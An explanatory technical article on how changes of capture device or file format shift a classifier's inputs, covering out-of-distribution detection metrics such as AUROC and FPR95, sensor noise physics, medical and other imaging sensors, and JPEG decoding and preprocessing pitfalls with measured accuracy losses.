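# Detecting unfamiliar inputs and withstanding sensor noise when a model meets data from a different sensor or format

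## Sensor shift, format shift and how detection is measured

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The model gave the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of patients when the scans came from the make of machine that supplied its training data, and for 46.6% when they came from another manufacturer's machine.

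A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values and a medical scan as a stack of such grids. These values depend on the scene or the patient, but also on the lens, the exposure settings, the device's software and the file format. A model trained on data from one device learns patterns specific to that device as well as patterns in the subject. When data come from another device, the model's accuracy can fall, but its predictions usually remain confident. Engineers try to keep the model accurate on the altered data, and they also build components that flag inputs unlike the training data so that a person or a backup system can take over.

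### What changes when the device changes

Write $x$ for an input, such as an image, and $y$ for the right answer, such as a diagnosis. The training examples come from a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the model meets in use:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x, y).$$

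The joint distribution factors into $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is given that input. In covariate shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In semantic shift, classes appear that were not in the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a change in the answers also changes the inputs, since new kinds of object make new kinds of image. A detector that uses only $x$ therefore receives unusual inputs in both cases and has to tell them apart if the difference matters.

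The two kinds of shift can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, one for the attributes that determine an image's category and one for everything else. An image of a familiar eye disease from a new scanner shifts only on the second axis. An image of a disease absent from the training set shifts only on the first axis if it comes from the old scanner, and on both if it comes from the new one.

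Sensors need a slightly finer account, because a device stands between the world and $x$. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable $z$ for the patient's actual anatomy and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. If the answer depends on the patient and not on the picture, as a laboratory diagnosis does, then

$$p(x, y) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

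A new scanner changes only the last factor, $p(x \mid z)$, because the images differ but the patients and their diseases are the same.

It is safer to define covariate shift by the scene or patient than by the pixels. Suppose one scanner records healthy tissue at brightness 120 and fluid at 60, while another records healthy tissue at 60 and fluid at 20. A value of 60 means fluid on the first scanner and healthy tissue on the second, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes at that value and, strictly speaking, the textbook condition for covariate shift fails. The condition that matters in practice still holds, because each patient's correct diagnosis is the same whichever scanner is used.

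Sensor shift is covariate shift caused by a different capture device or different settings on the same device. Changing the settings alone can alter an image greatly. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a darkened room and photographed them about 202,000 times, varying the room lights and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Some of the photographs lost the visual features that identify the object. The correct label for such a photograph is unchanged, but no model can recover it from the image, however much the model is trained.

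Format shift occurs after capture, when a different encoder, decoder or preprocessing step turns the same sensor data into different values of $x$. Examples include compressing an image more heavily and shrinking it with a different resizing method. Sensor shift and format shift both change $x$ but not the scene or its correct answer, so both are kinds of covariate shift.

Usage varies between fields. Castro and colleagues use "acquisition shift" for changes of scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol, which they say corresponds to what others call domain shift, and keep "covariate shift" for differences between patient populations. Work on safety monitoring tends to use "covariate shift" more broadly. For example, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor characteristics, weather and lighting among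 its causes.

Real deployment usually changes several factors at once. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model whose developers train it on high-resolution research scans, mostly of younger men, and then deploy it on ordinary hospital scanners. The images differ in quality and the patients differ in age, and a model trained on such data may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer risk. A different scanner can also change the label when the label comes from the image. For example, an expert who outlines a tumour by eye relies on the scan's resolution and contrast, so the outline may depend on the scanner.

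### Robustness and detection

Robustness is the ability to stay accurate on changed inputs. Researchers measure it by running the model on altered data with known answers and counting errors. Detection is the task of noticing that an input is unfamiliar. Researchers measure it by computing a separate score for each input and checking how well the scores distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, regardless of whether the model's answers are correct. Familiar inputs are called in-distribution because they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and unfamiliar ones are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

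Yang and colleagues observe that research has mostly used covariate shift to test robustness and semantic shift to test detection. Covariate shift leaves the classes unchanged, so the model should still classify inputs correctly. In semantic shift, the correct class is missing from the model's list, as when a food classifier receives a selfie. Sensor shift doesn't fit this division well. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants the model to keep working, but it also wants a warning if the model can't. Researchers disagree about whether an input that differs only in the sensor that produced it should count as out-of-distribution.

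Success at one task does not imply success at the other. Dario and colleagues note that a model may handle some out-of-distribution inputs correctly and still fail on some in-distribution ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would reject some scans the model reads well and accept some it misreads. The remedies differ too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that, depending on the shift, it may make sense to remove noise from an input, discard it or retrain the model.

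### Why a classifier always gives an answer

Detection has to be added to an ordinary classifier because the classifier has no way to abstain. Its last layer produces one raw number, or logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_K$ into values that look like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2} + \cdots + e^{\ell_K}}.$$

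Every $p_k$ is positive and they add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$. The classifier returns the class with the largest $p_k$, and it does this for a blank frame or a burst of static just as it does for a clear photograph, because each input produces $K$ numbers.

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of −5, −6 and −7 give the same values, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If low logits for every class indicate that the image resembles none of them, softmax removes that information. Doubling the first set to 4, 2 and 0 widens the differences and raises the top value to 0.87. Anything that scales up the logits can therefore make the classifier look more confident without making it more accurate.

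Yang and colleagues describe one way this happens. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages and spreads estimated from the training data. These statistics don't match other data, and the mismatch can make internal values and outputs abnormally large.

Some researchers have added a "none of these" class and trained it on collections of outlying examples. Somebody must supply those examples, and Yang and colleagues report that results can depend heavily on how closely they match the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. A developer who already had scans from the future device could use them as ordinary training data instead.

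### Scores, AUROC and FPR95

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute an OOD score alongside its prediction. They flag an input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the largest softmax value as the score, so higher means more familiar. For other scores, higher means less familiar, so a formula is of little use unless the reader knows which direction means unfamiliar.

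With any score, a detector can wrongly flag a familiar input or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Researchers usually summarise this trade-off across all thresholds in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual estimate, the fraction of test pairs that the score orders correctly, with ties counting one half.

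For example, suppose higher scores mean more familiar, and four familiar inputs score 9, 8, 7 and 4 while four unfamiliar inputs score 6, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each familiar input with each unfamiliar one gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The familiar scores 9, 8 and 7 are each higher than all four unfamiliar scores, which gives 12 correct pairs. The familiar score of 4 is higher than 3, 2 and 1 but lower than 6, which gives 3 more. The AUROC is the fraction of correct pairs, 15/16, or about 0.94.

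The name comes from a curve, and the same example produces it. Lower the threshold step by step and record what the detector accepts:

| Accept if the score is at least | Familiar inputs accepted | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. Its height is 0.75 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.94.

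FPR95 (FPR stands for "false-positive rate") describes one point on the curve. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, and lower is better. With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 4, the unfamiliar input scoring 6 is accepted too, and FPR95 is 25%. The definition depends on which group counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95% of anomalies.

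The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose the unfamiliar 3 in the example were a 5. Under the first definition, the detector must accept every score down to 4, so it wrongly accepts the unfamiliar 6 and 5, an error rate of 50%. Under the second, it must flag every score up to 6, so it wrongly flags only the familiar 4, an error rate of 25%. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both definitions in published work, sometimes without a statement of which was used.

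*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* identifies the best possible score in theory as the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, where higher means more unfamiliar. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs. The numerator is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which a developer does not know in advance. A score that comes close to the ideal for one new scanner may work poorly for the next.

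### Why a good AUROC does not give a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the familiar inputs score 0.504, 0.503, 0.502 and 0.501, and every unfamiliar input scores 0.500. The AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.5005 makes no errors, but raising the threshold to 0.5045 rejects every familiar input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one error-free threshold exists for the test data. It doesn't show where that threshold lies or how much room there is around it. They propose an alternative measure that rewards wide separation, although they acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes it. How much separation is enough depends on how far the scores drift between testing and use, which benchmark tables seldom include.

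A developer can set the threshold from familiar data alone, for instance at the score that 95% of familiar inputs exceed. This fixes the rate of false alarms, as long as familiar inputs in use resemble those in the test, but it doesn't fix the rate of misses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how widely the miss rate can vary with ODIN, a detector that uses the largest softmax value after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. Their classifier had learned ten classes of small photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, where its AUROC was 99.1%. At the same threshold, it accepted 50.9% of the images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, even though its AUROC there was 89.9%, which many readers would consider good.

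A stricter threshold accepts fewer unfamiliar images but rejects more familiar ones. When the same researchers tuned the threshold on a separate set of unfamiliar images, ODIN accepted only 17.0% of the house numbers but also rejected 19.6% of the familiar photographs. These test sets contain new classes, not new cameras, so the percentages do not carry over to sensor shift, although detection there also depends on the threshold. This dependence is often hidden in benchmark results because a new threshold is chosen for each unfamiliar dataset, which is impossible before data from a new device is available.

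The proportion of unfamiliar inputs also affects what fraction of alarms are correct, but AUROC does not account for it. Suppose a clinic processes 1,000 scans, 10 of them from an unfamiliar machine, with a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar scans and 5% of familiar ones. The detector will raise nine or ten correct alarms and about fifty false ones. If half the scans came from the unfamiliar machine, 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

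The number of false alarms becomes much larger on a continuous stream. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines detectors of abnormal events in surveillance video at ten frames a second, with thresholds that catch 90% of abnormal frames. The median detector raised about 31,931 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. This was partly because the detectors ranked frames no better than chance on datasets they had not trained on. But the median was still 26,406 an hour on the datasets they had trained on, where their ranking was better than chance.

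## How sensors turn a scene into numbers, and where noise enters

Classifiers and detectors both work from $x$, the numbers a device outputs. A camera produces these numbers through a series of physical and computational steps, and two cameras can differ at every step. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps in phones and in DSLRs, the larger cameras with interchangeable lenses.

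### From light to a raw number

Light passes through the lens and falls on a grid of photodiodes, usually one per pixel. Each photodiode turns some of the arriving photons into electrons and holds the charge until the exposure ends. Circuits then read out the charge, amplify it and convert it to a whole number.

The number of photons a photodiode collects depends on its area, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the shutter speed (how long the exposure lasts). A typical phone sensor measures about 5 × 4 mm, compared with 36 × 24 mm in many DSLRs. According to Delbracio and colleagues, a photodiode is roughly 4 microns wide in a DSLR and 1.5 microns or less in a phone, so the larger one collects about seven times as many photons under equal illumination. The smaller one also holds less charge, which narrows the range of brightness it can record.

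Aperture and shutter speed affect sharpness as well as brightness. Baek and colleagues explain that a larger aperture keeps a narrower range of distances in focus and that a slower shutter blurs anything that moves. Adjusting the brightness afterwards doesn't reverse either effect. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so their automatic exposure can vary only the exposure time and the amplification.

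The ISO setting controls the amplification, or gain. A higher ISO multiplies the signal but adds no photons. The converter then rounds the amplified voltage to one of a limited number of levels, 1,024 on a typical phone sensor and 4,096 to 16,384 on a DSLR. The output is the raw image.

Each raw pixel records only one colour, because a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the photodiodes. The wavelengths each filter passes depend on the sensor's make and model. Two cameras with different sensor models therefore give different raw values for the same red coat in the same light, even without noise.

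### Noise in the raw signal

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects $n$ electrons on average, the count in any one exposure follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$. This variation is called shot noise, and it would be present even in a perfect sensor. The readout circuits add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and has the same spread in bright and dark pixels.

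The variances of independent sources add. With a read noise of $r$ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n + r^2}}.$$

For a read noise of 5 electrons, this gives:

| Electrons collected | Shot noise | Total noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Read noise hardly matters at 1,000 electrons, but at 10 electrons it accounts for 25 of the 35 units of variance. If a DSLR photodiode collected 1,000 electrons, a phone photodiode with a seventh of the area would collect about 140. With the same read noise, the phone photodiode's signal-to-noise ratio would be about 11.

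A program that processes raw images sees pixel values, not electrons. The usual model for these values comes from Foi, Trimeche and colleagues (2008), in *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data*. It makes the noise variance a straight-line function of the expected pixel value $s$:

$$\text{variance} = a s + b.$$

The slope $a$ describes shot noise and the constant $b$ is the variance that remains in complete darkness. Both follow from the physics. Let the gain be $g$ raw levels per electron, so that $s = gn$. *Rawgment* (2022), a method for simulating raw images in varied conditions, separates the noise that enters before the amplifier from the noise that enters after it. If their standard deviations are $r_1$ electrons and $r_2$ levels, the total variance is

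$$g^2 n + g^2 r_1^2 + r_2^2 = g s + (g^2 r_1^2 + r_2^2),$$

so $a = g$ and $b = g^2 r_1^2 + r_2^2$. Changing the ISO changes both.

Suppose the gain is 0.5, the read noise is 5 electrons, all of it added before the amplifier, and a pixel collects 1,000 electrons. Its value is 500, with variance 0.5 × 500 + 0.25 × 25 ≈ 256 and standard deviation 16. If the exposure time is halved and the gain doubled, the pixel collects 500 electrons and its value is still 500, but the variance rises to 500 + 25 = 525 and the standard deviation to about 23. The second photograph is as bright as the first but has 43% more noise.

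High-ISO photographs are noisy mainly because photographers and automatic exposure use high ISO when there is little light. If the light stays the same, a higher gain multiplies the signal and the noise added before the amplifier equally, and it makes noise added after the amplifier smaller relative to the signal.

One pair of constants may not describe the noise in a whole image. *RPG-VST* (2026), a method for removing noise from raw images, fits a separate $a$ and $b$ to each of the four colour positions in the mosaic. Engineers can also measure the signal-independent noise directly from dark frames, which are exposures with all light blocked, as *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) does.

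### From the raw image to a photograph

A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, turns the raw image into a photograph. It subtracts the black level, a small positive value that the sensor reports even in darkness. It fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration* (2024) summarises the main steps that follow as a composition of functions, here with $D$ for the demosaicing step:

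$$x_{\text{rgb}} = \gamma(C(W(D(x_{\text{raw}})))).$$

Demosaicing ($D$) estimates the two missing colours at every pixel, white balance ($W$) compensates for the colour of the light, colour correction ($C$) converts the sensor's own colours to a standard set, and the tone curve ($\gamma$) redistributes brightness. Each of these steps also changes the noise, and noise reduction can come before them, after them, or both.

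In the simplest form of demosaicing, the green value at a red pixel is the average of its four green neighbours. If the noise in each neighbour is independent, the noise in the average has half the standard deviation of the noise in a single neighbour, but it is correlated with theirs. Noise that was independent from pixel to pixel therefore becomes small blotches. Most manufacturers use their own demosaicing algorithms, often with built-in sharpening, so the blotches differ between cameras.

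Noise reduction averages pixels that look alike. Stronger settings remove more noise but also more fine texture. Many phones also merge a burst of frames. Averaging eight well-aligned frames of a still scene cuts random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Delbracio and colleagues describe software that merges frames only partly in regions where they don't match, for example because something moved, so the noise can vary across a single photograph.

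White balance divides each colour channel by the estimated strength of the light in that channel. Under a warm lamp, the blue estimate might be half the green one, so the division doubles the blue values, along with their noise, relative to the green. Automatic white-balance algorithms estimate the light from the picture itself, so two cameras with different algorithms can correct the same scene differently.

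The tone curve compresses the sensor's wide range of levels into the 256 or 1,024 of the finished image, usually by brightening the shadows. For example, a square-root curve on a scale from 0 to 1 has a slope of $1/(2\sqrt{s})$ at brightness $s$. The slope is 5 at a brightness of 0.01 and 1 at 0.25, so the curve magnifies small fluctuations five times as much in the darker area. If the raw image has only shot noise, with variance $as$, the variance after the curve is about $as/(4s) = a/4$ at every brightness, so it no longer rises in a straight line with brightness. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) reports that, for real phone images, noise parameters estimated on raw data do not hold for the finished picture, and engineers have to fit new ones.

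Manufacturers choose many of these settings by taste. Delbracio and colleagues report that cameras sold in Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid colours than those sold in Europe and North America, even when the camera model is the same. Identical hardware can therefore produce a sensor shift between markets. Any format shift occurs after the chain ends and adds to these differences.

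### Random noise, fixed differences and ageing

Shot noise and read noise change with every exposure, while a camera's filter colours, black level, defective pixels and lens shading stay the same. Averaging 100 dark frames reduces the random noise tenfold but leaves the fixed pattern unchanged, so a technician can subtract that pattern from later images. Random noise cannot be subtracted this way because its values in later images are unknown.

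Ageing changes the fixed part slowly. Manufacturers record defective pixels before selling a camera, so the record omits any photodiode that fails later. Lamps dim, filters fade and lenses collect dirt. A correction that was accurate at installation becomes less accurate, although no two consecutive images differ noticeably. Comparing dark frames or pictures of a standard target from different dates reveals the drift. A repair or software update, by contrast, can change the fixed part suddenly.

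Strong random noise is often visible in a single image. A fixed difference may be too small to notice in one image but appears consistently across many images from the same device. Gradual ageing shows only in a series of images that spans months or years.

### Other sensors

An X-ray detector measures how much of the beam gets through the body. The beam's intensity falls exponentially with the amount of absorbing tissue, at a rate that depends on the energy of the X-rays, so changing the tube's settings changes the contrast between tissues as well as the brightness. In *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on mammograms from one hospital to tell whether a woman was under or over 58. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on similar-looking images from two other hospitals in the same country's screening programme. The researchers attribute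 the drop almost entirely to settings such as exposure, tube voltage and compression force. A separate model given only the settings predicted the age group correctly 56.75% of the time, a little above the 50% expected by chance, so the settings carried little information about age. But the hospitals also used different machines and software, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one setting. The researchers add that images from the training hospital can differ more from the training images than images from another hospital do.

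Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The scanner takes the logarithm of each measurement, which leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the detector counts $N$ photons. The error is about 0.01 for 10,000 photons and 0.1 for 100, and cutting the dose to a quarter doubles it. The standard reconstruction method then applies a filter, or kernel, to undo blur. Qurashi (2026) explains in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this filter amplifies the fluctuations in low-count measurements. A sharp kernel preserves fine edges and more of the noise, while a smooth kernel suppresses both, so the same measurements can yield different images. Newer methods reduce noise by reconstructing the image iteratively or with a neural network. Qurashi warns that strong settings can give tissue a blotchy or plastic-like texture,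 and that neural-network reconstruction can hide subtle findings, create structures that don't exist and change the results of other AI models that read the image.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records radio signals through receiver coils and computes an image from them. In *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) write the measurement as $y = Ax + n$. Here $x$ is the true image, $n$ is noise, and $A$ includes each coil's sensitivity and the choice of which measurements to skip to save time. Another manufacturer's scanner has a different $A$. A stronger magnet raises the signal and changes how quickly tissues recover between pulses, which alters their relative brightness. Ordinary MRI brightness has no standard unit, unlike CT values, which use water as a common reference. In *DSMRI*, Kushol, Wilman and colleagues (2023) review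 earlier comparisons of scanners. In one comparison of the same volunteers at several sites, the manufacturer caused the largest differences, followed by the scanner model. In another, changing from an 8-channel to a 32-channel head coil affected the results even with every other setting the same.

Digital slide scanners, which photograph stained tissue through a microscope, and satellites both record colour in bands. For band $k$, the recorded value is

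$$x_k = \int L(\lambda)\, T(\lambda)\, S_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is wavelength, $L$ is the light source, $T$ is the fraction of light that the tissue transmits or the ground reflects, and $S_k$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Two slide scanners can have different lamps and sensors, so the same slide gives two sets of colours. Two satellites may each have a band called "near-infrared" that covers a different range of wavelengths. For them $L$ is sunlight, and the atmosphere alters it on the way down and the reflected light on the way up.

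Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and many units sweep a vertical stack of beams around the vehicle. Beams 0.4° apart are about 0.35 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so about four of them hit a car 1.5 m tall. With half as many beams over the same vertical angle, only about two hit it. The car is then recorded as fewer points, although the distance measurements may be just as accurate.

Instead of capturing frames, each pixel in an event camera records an event whenever the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set threshold since its last event. When brightness doubles, the logarithm rises by 0.69, which produces six events at a threshold of 0.1 and three at a threshold of 0.2. The threshold also varies slightly from pixel to pixel, so a uniform change in the scene produces an uneven pattern of events.

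### How the change reaches the network

The early layers of an image network respond to fine texture. Many of their filters subtract neighbouring pixels, which would give zero on a flat grey wall if there were no noise. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Networks commonly then set negative values to zero, so noise that averages zero in the image produces a positive average output of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. In the two equally bright exposures above, $\sigma$ was 16 and 23, so the average output on a flat wall would rise from 9 to 13.

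*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that networks use such fine detail. Adding blurred pictures to an image classifier's training made its answers much less sensitive to traces of sharpening, resizing and compression. Blur alone had little effect on its sensitivity to traces of the camera and its settings, but combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced that sensitivity. This suggests that a camera leaves traces in colour as well as texture.

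Normalisation layers can carry the disturbance further. In use, batch normalisation applies the mean and spread stored from training to each internal value $z$:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer learned its statistics from flat walls at the lower noise level, where the filter's output has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 13. The layer maps that mean to 0. At the higher noise level the mean output is 13, which it maps to about 0.3, and the spread is 43% too wide. Later layers receive this offset at every position in the image, even though the wall is the same.

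Replacing only the stored statistics tests whether they cause part of the loss in performance. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes an earlier method that did this using images from the new source and improved performance on that source. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) applies the same idea to software-made noise and blur, which gives only indirect evidence about real cameras. Most transformer networks normalise each input with statistics from that input alone, so they have no stored averages to go out of date, but noise still alters their internal values.

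A network can also learn to recognise the device. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 visual encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They covered the central 95% of each photograph to remove nearly all information about its subject, then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match images with captions, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

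To find out whether these traces affect other tasks, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph and used it to search for the other photograph of the same subject among pictures of different subjects. The search failed more often when the pictures of different subjects came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder was almost always right when they came from the other type, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type. The subjects were identical in both conditions, so the camera must have caused the difference. But all the phones dated from 2018 or later and all the cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the effect may partly reflect the age of the equipment.

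Stojnić and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, because photographers stand further from the action. Focal length therefore helps to predict the caption. The researchers built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with strong, natural and weak links between subject and camera settings. Encoders trained on the strongly linked set confused camera with subject most and recognised subjects least well. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each class of object its own level of image compression. As they strengthened the link between class and compression, accuracy rose on test images with the same compression pattern and fell on ordinary ones. The networks also became better at identifying camera makes and apertures,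 which the researchers had not linked to anything.

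## File formats, decoders and preprocessing

After a camera saves its finished photograph as a file, other software opens the file, resizes the image and passes the pixel values to a network. Each step has several reasonable implementations that give slightly different values, so a format shift can occur even when the camera stays the same. For a typical classifier, most of these differences lower accuracy by about a point or less, but one wrong assumption about a file can ruin every image. A model can also learn to use the format itself as evidence for the answer.

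### How one captured image becomes different inputs

JPEG is the most common lossy image format. An encoder separates the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each of a set of wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result. With a table entry of 10, the encoder stores a coefficient of 37 as 4, and the decoder restores it as 40. With an entry of 80, the encoder stores the same coefficient as 0, and the pattern disappears from the block. Lower quality settings use larger entries, which usually remove fine texture first. Saving the picture as a JPEG again repeats the rounding.

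To rebuild a block, the decoder multiplies the stored numbers by the table entries to recover the coefficients $F(k,l)$, then computes each pixel:

$$f[m,n] = \sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{l=0}^{7}\alpha(k)\,\alpha(l)\,F(k,l)\cos\frac{(2m+1)\pi k}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)\pi l}{16},$$

where $\alpha(0)=\sqrt{1/8}$ and every other $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2/8}$. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), this sum takes up most of the decoding time, so some libraries use faster approximations. The JPEG standard allows this, because it does not require decoders to agree to the last bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out. If the exact value of a pixel is 117.5, one library may compute 117.49 and round down to 117, while another computes 117.51 and rounds up to 118.

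Speed gives engineers a reason to change decoders. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, timed 12 decoders on a mixture of camera originals and social-media copies. The fastest ran about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow, a widely used Python library.

Colour conversion also adds rounding errors. Many hardware decoders produce YUV, which stores brightness and two colour differences, while most networks take red, green and blue (RGB). Under a common television standard, the RGB colour (200, 50, 50) becomes (97, 106, 194) in YUV and converts back to (200, 49, 50). Many devices also keep only one pair of colour values for every 2 × 2 block of pixels, which cuts storage from 24 bits per pixel to 12 but smears colour across sharp edges. Channel order can cause a much larger error. OpenCV, another popular library, returns blue first, so a program that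 reads the first channel as red will turn a red coat blue.

Resizing methods differ in how many pixels they combine. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 200 and a program halves its width. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies every second pixel, so the row becomes all 0 or all 200, while averaging each pair gives 100. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the nearest four pixels, and bicubic resizing uses sixteen. Methods with the same name also differ between libraries. When shrinking an image, Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area, while OpenCV's still uses four pixels.

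Numerical precision affects the calculations inside the network more than it affects the input. A phone or embedded chip may replace 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers by dividing each value by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 0.05, the values 1.23 and 1.26 both become 25, which stands for 1.25.

### 12-bit values in a 16-bit file

Many medical and industrial sensors record 12 bits per pixel, which gives values from 0 to 4,095. Software often saves these values in a 16-bit file, which has room for values up to 65,535. If the loading program assumes that the file uses the whole range, it divides by 65,535 to scale the pixels between 0 and 1. The brightest possible pixel then becomes

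$$\frac{4095}{65535} \approx 0.0625,$$

and the model receives a nearly black image.

The usual normalisation step does not correct this scaling error. For the red channel, it commonly subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, the mean and standard deviation of a large collection of ordinary photographs. A correctly scaled image then covers the range from −2.1 to 2.2, but the wrongly scaled one covers only −2.1 to −1.8. Dividing by 4,095 instead fixes the error completely, but converting the same data to 8 bits merges every 16 neighbouring levels into one, and no later step can separate them.

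*Challenges and Pitfalls* shows that swapping the order of normalisation and conversion between number types changed the predictions of Inception-v3, an image classifier. In an extreme case, dividing by 255 in whole-number arithmetic turns every value below 255 into 0.

### How much accuracy these differences cost

*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of the smaller differences on more than 20 vision models. The researchers trained each model with one fixed pipeline and tested it with others, using four decoders, up to 11 resizing methods, a conversion to YUV and back, and lower numerical precision. The table gives the loss for four of the models, in percentage points of accuracy for the classifiers and in points of mean average precision (a score out of 100) for the object detector.

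| Change between training and use | MCUNet, a tiny classifier | ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier | Swin-Tiny, a transformer classifier | Faster R-CNN, an object detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Resizing, average | 4.02 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Resizing, worst method | 9.31 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
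| All changes combined | 9.97 | 3.95 | 4.93 | 10.67 |

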